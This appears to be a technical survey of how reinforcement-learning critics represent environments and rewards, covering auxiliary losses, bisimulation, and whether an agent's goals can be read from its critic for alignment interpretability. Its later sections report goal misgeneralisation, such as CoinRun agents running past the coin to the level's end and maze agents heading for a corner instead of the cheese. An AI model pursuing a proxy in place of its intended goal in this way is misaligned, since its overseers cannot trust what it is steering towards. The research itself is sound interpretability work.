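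Bisimulation distance can differ greatly from spatial distance. On the ring with one goal and a random walk, two states at the same distance from the goal on opposite sides have a bisimulation distance of 0. The goal is 3.97 from its neighbour but 1.68 from the state opposite it, because two agents that start an odd number of steps apart, as neighbours do, can never collect the reward at the same moment. Before the agent finds any reward, every distance is 0, so the loss pulls the representations of all states towards a single point and adds to the risk of feature collapse.

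MICo, a widely used variant, draws the two next states independently instead of searching for the best pairing, which makes its target easy to estimate from samples. Because the draws are independent, a state with a random future has a positive distance from itself. Other variants replace the plain distance between features with a learned one. *PAMD* (2026) points out that an unconstrained distance module can match the target while the loss does little to shape the encoder underneath, so a low bisimulation loss does not guarantee that the features have the intended geometry.

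The coefficients c_R and c_T set how much differences in immediate reward count relative to later differences. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to fixing them in advance, because the relative importance of the two terms varies between tasks and during training. Their version adapts the weights, and it was effective in experiments on two sets of simulated control tasks.

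An agent's success is hard to credit to the metric itself. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), a large comparison of these methods, notes that many of them also use a self-prediction loss. It cites an earlier study in which plain reward prediction plus self-prediction beat one of the bisimulation methods on tasks with distracting images. The 2025 paper also found that layer normalisation, a standard way to rescale activations, affected performance.

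### Other policies and other discount factors

Extra heads can also predict the task's own reward under different policies or discount factors. When there are many heads with frozen random readouts, every column of Φ receives the same average of these tasks, because each readout involves every column.

On the ring, the averaging can erase information that the individual tasks contain. Suppose half of the heads evaluate an agent that always moves clockwise, and half evaluate one that always moves anticlockwise. For the clockwise agent at γ = 0.9, the goal has value 1.76, and the states 1 to 7 steps before it have values 1.58, 1.42, 1.28, 1.15, 1.04, 0.93 and 0.84. All eight values differ, so this value function alone would identify the agent's position. The average of the two policies is the random walk, whose value function gives the same value to states equally far from the goal on either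 side.

Lyle and Rowland show that the averaging stops if each task's readouts start in a subspace orthogonal to the others'. In the simplest arrangement, the clockwise heads read only the first half of the columns and the anticlockwise heads only the second half. Each half of Φ then converges to the limit for its own policy. Separate subspaces would not help much on this ring if the tasks used different discount factors, because a random walk's value function is symmetric around the goal at every γ. The critic would gain columns, but they still would not distinguish states to the left of the goal from those to the right. Lyle and Rowland suggest that initialising heads this way might make auxiliary tasks more useful, but their Atari experiments compared other methods.

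### Random cumulants on Atari

Those 2021 experiments used agents that are now old, but they tested a direct prediction of the theory. Random cumulants always provide a prediction target, so they should help most where the features would otherwise collapse for lack of reward.

Lyle and Rowland added random cumulants to a double DQN agent and compared it with the plain agent, two kinds of ensemble and QR-DQN. They tested the agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pong*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Seaquest*, *Q\*bert* and a version of *Pong* without the penalty for conceding a point. The agent with random cumulants generally did well in the two sparse-reward games, especially *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also improved in the dense-reward games, where Lyle and Rowland had expected it to do worse, although its learning was unstable in *Seaquest*.

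The improvement in dense-reward games is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the features there already had enough reward signal. Random cumulants could have helped in some other way, and game scores don't show whether the features moved towards the smooth modes. The sparse-reward evidence is also limited. Lyle and Rowland tried to make sparse versions of the other three dense games in the same way, but no agent learned to play them.

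### Moving the goal in a maze

A more direct test is to freeze a critic's features, move the goal and measure how quickly an agent can learn the new task. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents in a 15 × 15 maze with a reward of 1 at a single goal, using one of eight auxiliary losses or none. They then froze each network's features and trained a new value network on them for each of 173 possible goal locations. With 150 sets of features, this made 25,950 combinations of features and goal.

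The features of many ordinary ReLU networks worked very well for goals similar to the original one, but worse than learning from scratch for dissimilar goals. Similarity was measured with the successor representation, which takes the maze's walls into account. We would expect this pattern if training had tied the features to the original reward. The most useful auxiliary loss for ReLU networks was learning to reach five additional goals, at the corners and centre of the maze. Reward prediction and input reconstruction were generally not useful.

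The activation function mattered more than any auxiliary loss. Wang and colleagues also tried the fuzzy tiling activation, which turns a layer of 32 numbers into 640 features, most of them zero, by sorting each number into bins. Networks with this activation transferred well even without an auxiliary loss. Learning to reach the five additional goals made their transfer worse. Successor features were among the best auxiliary losses for these networks, although they were among the worst for ReLU networks.

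Wang and colleagues defined two scores relevant to the difference between a map and a value function. Dynamics awareness measures how much closer a state's features are to those of its successor than to those of a random state. Diversity is high if states with similar values can have very different features. On the ring at γ = 0.9, by my calculation, a feature equal to V scores 0.25 for both dynamics awareness and diversity, and the two one-wave modes score 0.39 and 0.55. A pair of states with exactly equal values contributes the same amount to the diversity score whether their features are identical or far apart.

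In the maze, ReLU features with low diversity transferred badly. Training towards the five extra goals raised both dynamics awareness and transfer performance in ReLU networks, and lowered both in networks with the fuzzy tiling activation. The features that transferred best had medium to high dynamics awareness, but not the highest.

None of the frozen features helped when the new value function had to be linear in them. If the last layer had contained a good set of smooth modes, linear readouts should have worked for at least some goals, so the reusable information was probably not stored in that form. The ReLU layer's 32 features were too few to fit the value functions of 173 arbitrary goals exactly, but the other networks did no better with 640.

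Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements on Rainbow agents trained on the default versions of three Atari games. The features transferred to other versions of the same games. The trained agents generally scored higher than a randomly initialised network on every measure except dynamics awareness.

### Adding losses to the actor or the critic

Garcin and colleagues tested how auxiliary losses change what the features encode. They added MICo, dynamics prediction, data augmentation (random changes to the images) or prediction of an action's advantage to PPO and two related algorithms, applying each to the actor or the critic. They applied their four information measures to Procgen games and to continuous-control tasks with distracting background videos.

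MICo usually increased the information in the critic's features about value, the training level and the next features, and reduced the information about the action. Dynamics prediction generally had the opposite effect on all four measures. Data augmentation changed little, and advantage prediction had inconsistent effects. The losses affected the actor's features in much the same way.

MICo therefore pushes a critic further towards the kind of features that a separate critic already learns, which predict value and one another but contain little information about actions. Dynamics prediction adds the missing action information, which makes the features more like a map in one respect. It also reduces their information about the next features, which is harder to reconcile with its name. Some of this drop may occur because the features contain less information about the level, which consecutive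 features share.

Adding an auxiliary loss to the critic also changed the actor's features, even when the two networks shared no weights. Changing PPO's critic changes the policy, and therefore the data the agent collects. With MICo on the critic, the collected observations usually contained more information about value and the next observation. With dynamics prediction, they contained more information about the actions. In PPO, the share of the available value information that the actor's features captured did not change significantly, which suggests that the features changed because the data changed, not because information passed between the networks.

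This bias in the data generally made performance worse. Procgen had a strange exception, where advantage prediction on the actor had no effect by itself and MICo on the critic was harmful, but the two together improved PPO sharply. Agents with different auxiliary losses also see different states, so isolating a loss's effect on the features requires training the critics on the same recorded data.

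### Maps that include reward

The default representation builds some of the reward into the map. Tse and colleagues study it without discounting, in environments where every nonterminal state has a negative reward. If κ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the fixed reference policy, here called the default policy, and P_d is the transition matrix under that policy, then

Z = [diag(exp(−r/κ)) − P_d]⁻¹

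where diag(…) is a matrix with the listed numbers on its diagonal. Both representations are sums over all paths from s to s′, in which each path counts according to its probability. The successor representation multiplies that probability by γ raised to the length of the path, and the default representation multiplies it by exp(path reward/κ).

With κ = 1.3, the value Tse and colleagues used for shaping, a path through three cells with a reward of −1 each has a factor of exp(−3/1.3), or about 0.1. If the middle cell has a reward of −20 instead, the factor is about 0.00000004. The successor representation at γ = 0.9 gives 0.73 in both cases. Such tiny factors can make the calculation of Z and its eigenvectors unstable.

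Tse and colleagues tested the default representation in four grid worlds where the shortest route to the goal crossed tiles with a reward of −20. They used the leading eigenvector of each representation they compared as a potential for reward shaping. Agents with the default representation's potential learned to go around the tiles and did significantly better than all the alternatives, while the successor representation's potential led agents along the shorter, worse route. Without the bad tiles, the two potentials worked about equally well.

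The leading eigenvector can also guide exploration by defining longer courses of action that the agent adds to its choices. With the default representation, agents avoided the bad tiles better but visited slightly fewer states. Another experiment used the size of a state's row in Z as a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. In RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem, the average total reward was about 25,000 without a bonus, 1.2 million with one from the successor representation and 3.0 million with one from the default representation. In a second problem, SixArms, the average was also higher with the default representation, but the confidence intervals were wider than the averages.

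To test transfer, Tse and colleagues placed four goals in a four-room grid and changed the rewards at the goals. Default features, a compressed form of the default representation, directly gave the best policy for each new set of rewards, whereas successor features could only guarantee a policy at least as good as those already learned. But if the bad tiles moved, only the successor features would remain usable.

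In terms of the intervention test, then, the default representation has reward content for the states along the way and none for the goals. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the part that concerns the goals:

M = (R⁻¹ − P_S)⁻¹P_T

Here R is a diagonal matrix with exp(r/κ) for each nonterminal state. P_S contains the transitions between nonterminal states under the default policy, and P_T contains the transitions from nonterminal to terminal states under the same policy. M has one row per nonterminal state and one column per terminal state, so it needs far less storage than Z if there are few terminal states. Multiplying M by the vector of exp(r/κ) for the terminal states gives exp(V/κ), where V is the optimal value in this setting. An agent can learn M from experience by moving the row for its current state towards exp(r/κ)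 times the row for the next state. Unlike methods that rely on eigenvectors, this does not require reversible transitions.

How well M maps the environment depends on the number of terminal states. If there is only one, M has a single column proportional to exp(V/κ), which is the value function on a different scale. If there are many, M gives each state's reward-weighted closeness to every terminal state, which locates the state much as distances to landmarks would.

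Esterhuysen and Jonsson repeated the 2025 experiments. The terminal representation matched the default representation in shaping and transfer and nearly matched it in RiverSwim, with 2.91 million against 2.93 million. It scored lower in SixArms, with 2.4 million against 3.1 million. Their RiverSwim result for the successor representation was only 98,000, about a twelfth of what Tse and colleagues had found, so the size of the advantage over the successor representation is uncertain. All of these experiments used tables in small environments. A deep critic could learn the terminal or default representation as an auxiliary target, since both have TD-style updates, but their effect on a trained network's features is unknown.

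### Expected effects and evidence

| Auxiliary target | Environment content | Reward content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cumulants | More, mainly smooth modes | Only through the policy | Theory with frozen readouts; better scores in sparse Atari games (Lyle and Rowland) |
| Successor features | More, under the current policy | Whatever the predicted features already contain | Good or bad for transfer, depending on the activation function (Wang and colleagues) |
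| Latent self-prediction | More, including slow but irrelevant processes | Extends what other losses put in | Theory (Voelcker and colleagues); plots from a foraging task |
| Next observation | More, but dependent on appearance | Only through the policy | Theory and partial support in MinAtar (Voelcker and colleagues) |
| Dynamics prediction | More about actions | Less information about value | Measured in Procgen (Garcin and colleagues) |
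| Immediate reward | Little by itself | More, but only about the next reward | Generally no help for transfer (Wang and colleagues) |
| MICo and other bisimulation losses | Only differences that affect reward | More | Value information up and action information down in Procgen (Garcin and colleagues) |
| Other policies or discount factors | That of the average task, unless readouts start in separate subspaces | More | Theory only (Lyle and Rowland) |
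| Default or terminal representation | Paths weighted by reward | Rewards along the way, but not at the goals | Small tabular environments (Tse and colleagues; Esterhuysen and Jonsson) |

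## Whether an agent's goals can be read from its critic

A critic gives every state a number, but the states with the highest numbers are not necessarily the agent's goals. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an essay on AI alignment, suggests that a system's values, and therefore its goals, may be much easier to interpret and edit through its critic than through the rest of the system. A goal here means an outcome that the agent keeps steering towards when its circumstances change, such as reaching a coin wherever it is placed.

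The step from critic to goal needs four premises:

1. In states like those in training, the critic predicts the training reward that the agent will collect.
2. We can separate the reward in these predictions from the environment's dynamics.
3. In unfamiliar states, the critic's values show which goal the agent has learned.
4. The agent pursues what the critic values.

Each premise needs separate evidence, because a critic could predict reward perfectly on every training state and still have no influence on what the agent does next.

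### How well critics predict the training reward

Training pushes a critic towards accurate predictions, but large critics often become only partly accurate. Much of the evidence comes from language models trained with PPO to solve mathematics problems. In this setting, a state is the text written so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the only reward is given at the end for a correct answer. To estimate the true value of a state, researchers have the model finish the same partial solution many times and count how often it succeeds.

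*VinePPO* (2024) compared PPO's value network with estimates of this kind. The network's accuracy started low and rose gradually to 65 per cent, but for most of training it was hardly better than chance at picking the best next step. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a standard PPO critic picked the better of two partial solutions 78 per cent of the time at the last position tested (guessing would give 50 per cent), and a modified critic reached about 94 per cent. In choosing the best of several partial solutions, the standard critic scored only about 15 per cent on a scale adjusted for chance.

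*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern behind such errors, which it calls value flattening. The true value can change sharply when the model makes a decisive step or a mistake, while the critic's predictions barely move. During training, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each response.

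The loss function is part of the explanation. With one reward R at the end and no discounting, every position in a response has the same target, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the prediction at position t and v̄ is the mean prediction. If the response succeeds (R = 1) and the predictions at four positions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average squared error is 0.30. Of this, 0.25 comes from the mean being too low and 0.05 from the differences between predictions. Training therefore penalises those differences directly.

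This penalty does not make flat predictions correct, because the squared error is still smallest at a state's true value when many responses pass through that state. But a language model rarely writes the same partial solution twice, so most states have only one target. Training on neighbouring states, which differ by one token, also changes the critic in nearly the same way. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only a few well-separated positions per response, its error fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through the response.

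Li and colleagues also found flattening outside language models. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal and fails if it falls into a hole, so the value of a cell is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training set-up, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate. This smoothing reduces the sharp drop in value beside a hole, so a smooth value map of a large maze is not evidence that the agent ignores the holes.

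### Editing the states of a Crafter agent

With known transitions and accurate values, we can recover the reward exactly. In a complicated game nobody has a full table of transitions, but we can alter one thing in a state and see how the value changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this for a PPO critic in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft.

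Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and many of them require earlier ones. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, -0.1 for each point of health it loses, and 0.1 for each point it regains. It sees only the area around it and its own inventory and condition, and has no memory. Naderi and colleagues trained the agent for 10 billion steps, froze its critic and recorded 10,000 episodes. They then edited the recorded states, used the game's rules to decide which version of each state should have the highest value, and counted how often the critic gave that version the highest value.

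The agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond and compared the critic's values for four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They left out states where the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe. The version with both had the highest value in 95.6 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent expected by chance. Similar tests gave 87.7 per cent for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and 99.3 per cent for a ripe plant compared with an unripe one.

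A critic could pass the diamond test without connecting the diamond to the pickaxe. If it added 0.3 for a diamond and 0.2 for a pickaxe, it would value the version with both at 0.5, more than the other three. A stricter test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it does not. Simple addition is unlikely here, since extra inventory items usually lower this critic's value. The test is also limited because the edits replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can mine too, and because all the states came from successful runs.

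Even if the critic does connect the diamond with the pickaxe, two different games would produce the same values. In the real game, trying to mine a diamond without the pickaxe does nothing. In an imaginary version, any agent can mine the diamond, but only one with the pickaxe gets the reward. An optimal agent would never mine the diamond early in the imaginary game, so its values would be the same in both. The pickaxe requirement is part of the dynamics in the real game and part of the reward in the imaginary one, and the edits show only the combined effect. We can tell which game is the real one because we know Crafter's rules. Q-values could distinguish the two, because mining without the pickaxe wastes the diamond in the imaginary version, but PPO's critic doesn't estimate Q-values.

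The critic's values for water and food also reflect reward and dynamics together. After the first drink, water brings no direct reward, but thirst eventually reduces health. The critic should therefore value nearby water most when the agent is both thirsty and weak. It did so in 82 per cent of cases, and the corresponding figure for food was 83 per cent. Someone who did not know the rules could not tell from these values whether Crafter rewards drinking or punishes thirst.

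### When success lowers the value

The critic's predictions started high in each episode and fell close to zero by the end. Because each achievement gives reward only once, the reward still available shrinks as the agent succeeds, and an agent without memory needs some sign of what it has already done. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic used the inventory for this. They swapped the inventories of an early state and a late state from each episode. In 89.1 per cent of episodes, both states had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one.

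A critic's values are easy to misread because they count only future reward. Suppose an agent can expect a reward of 2 from two remaining achievements, one of which is collecting wood. When it collects the wood, it receives 1 and the value falls from 2 to about 1. An interpreter who looked only at the values would see a state with wood rated below the same state without it, and might wrongly conclude that the agent avoids wood. To judge the action, the interpreter needs the reward plus the discounted next value, r + γV(s′). This problem does not arise in CoinRun or a maze with one goal, because the episode ends at the reward.

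The critic also helped to explain why the agent died by walking into lava in 69 per cent of the recorded episodes. Losing a health point and regaining it ten steps later changes the return by about −0.01 at γ = 0.99, so an agent with no achievements left within reach can only lose reward by continuing. An agent dying slowly of hunger or thirst loses 0.1 in reward for each health point, while lava ends the episode without a penalty. In 99.2 per cent of the states just before the agent entered lava, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below out of 9. The critic's prediction was negative in 71.8 per cent of these states.

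Negative predictions fit the idea that the agent was cutting its losses. But if the agent was certain to step into the lava, its future reward was zero, and an accurate critic would have predicted zero. The negative values would be accurate only if the agent often did something else in those states.

Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped ending episodes this way, and it did much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. This suggests that the reward function caused the habit, although each version was trained only once. The critic was a reasonable guide to the original agent's behaviour because the designers had accidentally given the agent little reason to avoid dying.

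### The coin and the end wall

The Crafter tests edited states from the agent's own runs. CoinRun is a harder test, in which training leaves several possible goals open. In this platform game, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still handled obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it trained on.

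Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. On the training levels, the critic's predictions rose as the agent approached the coin, so the critic would have appeared to assign value to the coin.

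The actor had learned something different from the critic. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's value was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin was in training. An agent that sought the highest value would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

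In training, the coin was always at the wall, and moving right led to both. Touching the coin ended the episode, so neither the actor nor the critic was trained on anything past the wall. The critic's values came to depend on the wall, while the actor learned to move right. They diverged even though they shared a convolutional network and differed only in the layers above it.

It is unclear why the critic assigns a high value to a wall without a coin. This prediction is false, because no reward is coming. The critic might treat the wall itself as rewarding, or as a sign that a coin is within reach. The first would be an error about the reward and the second an error about the dynamics, but both would produce the same output. Letcher and colleagues suggest viewing a transition model that fits an agent's values as one possible belief of the agent about its environment. But their method for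 extracting such a model requires a known reward, which is what we want to find here.

The critic does show where further training would push the actor. PPO estimates the advantage of a step as roughly r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the value is 9 at the wall and 6 just beyond it. With γ = 0.999, as in these experiments, stepping through the wall has an estimated advantage of about −3. If training continued on these levels, PPO would make the actor less likely to pass the wall until the critic learned that no reward arrives at the wall either.

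*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can leave such substitutes for the true goal, or proxies, in place. If pursuing the proxy gives different results from pursuing the true goal in only 1 per cent of training levels, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses about 1 per cent of the available reward, assuming every level offers the same reward. The paper proves that training for average reward is vulnerable to this problem when such levels are rare enough, and that minimising the agent's worst-case shortfall in reward is robust to it.

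In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. Langosco and colleagues reported only the change in behaviour, so we do not know whether the critic's values also shifted from the wall to the coin.

### Attribution maps

Comparing values with and without a coin requires first guessing that the coin might matter. Attribution doesn't require this guess because it calculates how much each pixel affects the output. Langosco and colleagues calculated the gradient of the critic's value with respect to every pixel. In the result, the wall stood out at least as much as the coin, which fits the comparison of 950 images.

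But the coin also stood out in some of the maps, although removing it had no measurable effect on the average value. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in colour, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing an object. The signs were also unreliable, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value even though the agent has to dodge them.

Researchers applied attribution to a CoinRun agent in 2020. On ordinary levels, their maps showed coins raising the value and obstacles lowering it. In one episode, the predicted chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. When others later tested the same agent with the coin in random places, it ran past the coin to the end of the level, although the maps had suggested that the coin was its goal.

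The 2020 researchers also tested whether a feature they had found affected the agent's behaviour. They edited the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws, and its failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.4 to 12.8 per cent of levels. Failures from other causes hardly changed. This is better evidence about the agent than a value map is, because it shows that the actor depended on the feature.

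### Probes for value

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a quantity from a network's activations. They can use one to look for value inside an actor, which has no value output.

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, looked for value estimates in PPO agents that played *Pong* against each other. One method used a probe that received no value labels. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the probe's output for one player's view of the game should be the negative of its output for the other's. The probe found value only in the critic's late layers. In other layers it found which side the ball was on or which side it was moving towards. Both features reverse when the players swap views, so they satisfy the condition as well as value does.

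Dumas and colleagues found value in the policy network only when they trained a probe with the critic's outputs as labels. Such a probe can sometimes compute a quantity that the network itself never computes, so this result is weak evidence that the policy network uses value. The researchers did not measure how accurate their probes were.

A successful probe may also detect something that is only correlated with value. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied an agent that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. Its value probes probably counted the squares the agent was about to step on, a number that almost fully determines the value. Such probes would reveal how long the agent's plan is but not what the plan is for.

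Networks that have never learned to act can contain much the same signal. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trained probes on robot policies, which turn images and instructions into actions, and on DINOv2 and CLIP, vision models with no training in control, and found a value-like signal of about equal strength in both groups. The task and the time elapsed did not account for the signal, because with both held fixed, the probes still ordered high-value and low-value moments correctly at least 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with at most 51.2 per cent for shuffled controls. The vision models presumably encode facts about the scene, such as whether an object has reached its place, and the probe turns those facts into a value.

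*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) replaces the separate critic used in training with a small probe that predicts the expected reward for a prompt from the language model's internal states. This prediction mostly depends on how likely the model is to answer correctly. A hard question gets a low value even if the model's goal is the same, so the probe measures difficulty and ability more than any goal.

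### Which agents act on their values

The fourth premise holds by construction for a value-based agent such as DQN, because its Q-values determine its actions. If such an agent's Q-values favoured returning to the wall in CoinRun, the agent would return to it. The critic might still have learned the wrong goal, but the agent would have that goal too, and an interpreter could find it by comparing Q-values for the available actions.

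Other agents use a critic to choose among actions that an actor proposes. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The actor only learns to imitate the data, and the critic selects among its proposals when the agent acts. The critic therefore steers behaviour only within the range of the actor's proposals. If each proposal has a 1 per cent chance of being the action with the highest Q-value, that action is available in only about 10 per cent of decisions when the critic chooses among ten proposals, and in 63 per cent when it chooses among 100.

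More often, the actor trains against the critic and then acts alone, and how much it learns from the critic depends on the training rule. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared rules for turning a trained value function into a policy. One imitated the actions in the dataset, giving more weight to those the critic rated highly. Another adjusted the actor's actions to raise their Q-values while keeping them close to the data. The second rule did as well as the first or better in 15 of 16 settings. On one simulated cheetah task, with the same value-learning method, the second averaged 131 and the first 78. Agents with equally good critics can therefore behave quite differently.

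Park and colleagues also found that the actor's behaviour in states outside its training data often limited performance. Using the value function to adjust the policy while the agent was running improved the results, so the critic contained information that the actor had not learned. This makes it harder to predict behaviour in new situations from the critic, because the actor is least likely to follow the critic there.

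A similar gap exists in language models that act as agents, even though they have no critic. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested three models on a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles, where the model sees only the four adjacent cells. They trained a linear probe on the model's hidden state to predict the distance to the goal after each possible move, given what the model had seen so far. In 34 to 58 per cent of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in under 2 per cent.

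The probe's labels came from the researchers' shortest-path calculation, so the probe might have been combining facts about the map instead of finding a value that the model had computed. It did work in states where an obstacle forced a detour and simple distance to the goal gave the wrong answer. But when Luo and colleagues shifted the activations along the probe's direction, scaled to the intended change in value, the model's choices hardly changed. A different edit, based on how activations naturally change when the value of an action changes, had a more consistent effect in the later layers. Using it during the task raised one model's success rate from 14 to 30 per cent on 100 new maps. So the directions that let researchers read value do not always affect what the model does.

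### Looking for the goal in the actor

If the actor chooses the actions, an interpreter can look for the goal in the actor. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an actor that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes divided, predicted which it would do with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Any single description of this agent's goal would be wrong in many mazes.

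About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels affected behaviour by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the dividing point changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

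These edits gave only partial control. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of them, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Still, the experiments directly test whether a representation guides the agent. Inferring an agent's goals from its critic requires the same kind of test, but this can't be done in a PPO agent with separate policy and critic networks, because editing the critic after training doesn't change the agent's behavior.

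### What a map-like, reward-specific or blank critic can show

If the critic's features stay the same when the reward moves and the policy is held fixed, an interpreter can conclude that the critic distinguishes places and encodes something about how they connect, at least along the routes in its training data. A feature that is active in one room is then no evidence of a goal there, and the interpreter has to recover the training reward from the complete value function and the known transitions. Whether the agent pursues that reward depends on how it chooses actions.

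If the features change when only the reward moves, they are better evidence of what training rewarded, including any shaping. But a state may have a high value because it contains the reward, lies on the way to it, or contains something that always appeared beside it. The interpreter should list everything that coincided with the reward in training and build states that separate these possibilities, as the moved coin and the permeable wall did. Both the actor and the critic need testing in those states, because in CoinRun the results differed between them. If success uses up the reward, as in Crafter, the interpreter also has to compare actions by r + γV(s′), since the values alone would rank them wrongly.

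An agent can have a goal even if its critic gives nearly the same value everywhere. *WCM* (2026) reports on robot policies trained by a PPO-like method with the value fixed at zero in every state. Compared with policies trained with a learned critic, they performed similarly on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. Several methods for training language models, including GRPO and DAPO, use no critic.

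A blank critic can arise because the agent never found a reward, because it has already collected everything, because every step gives the same reward, or because a shaping potential already contains the values. The training code shows whether there was any shaping to undo, and evaluating the agent from many starting points shows whether it ever collects reward. To check whether the critic has flattened values that should vary, the interpreter can average the returns from repeated runs that start in the same state. None of these checks identifies the goal of an agent that misgeneralises, so the interpreter still has to change the environment and see what the agent steers towards.
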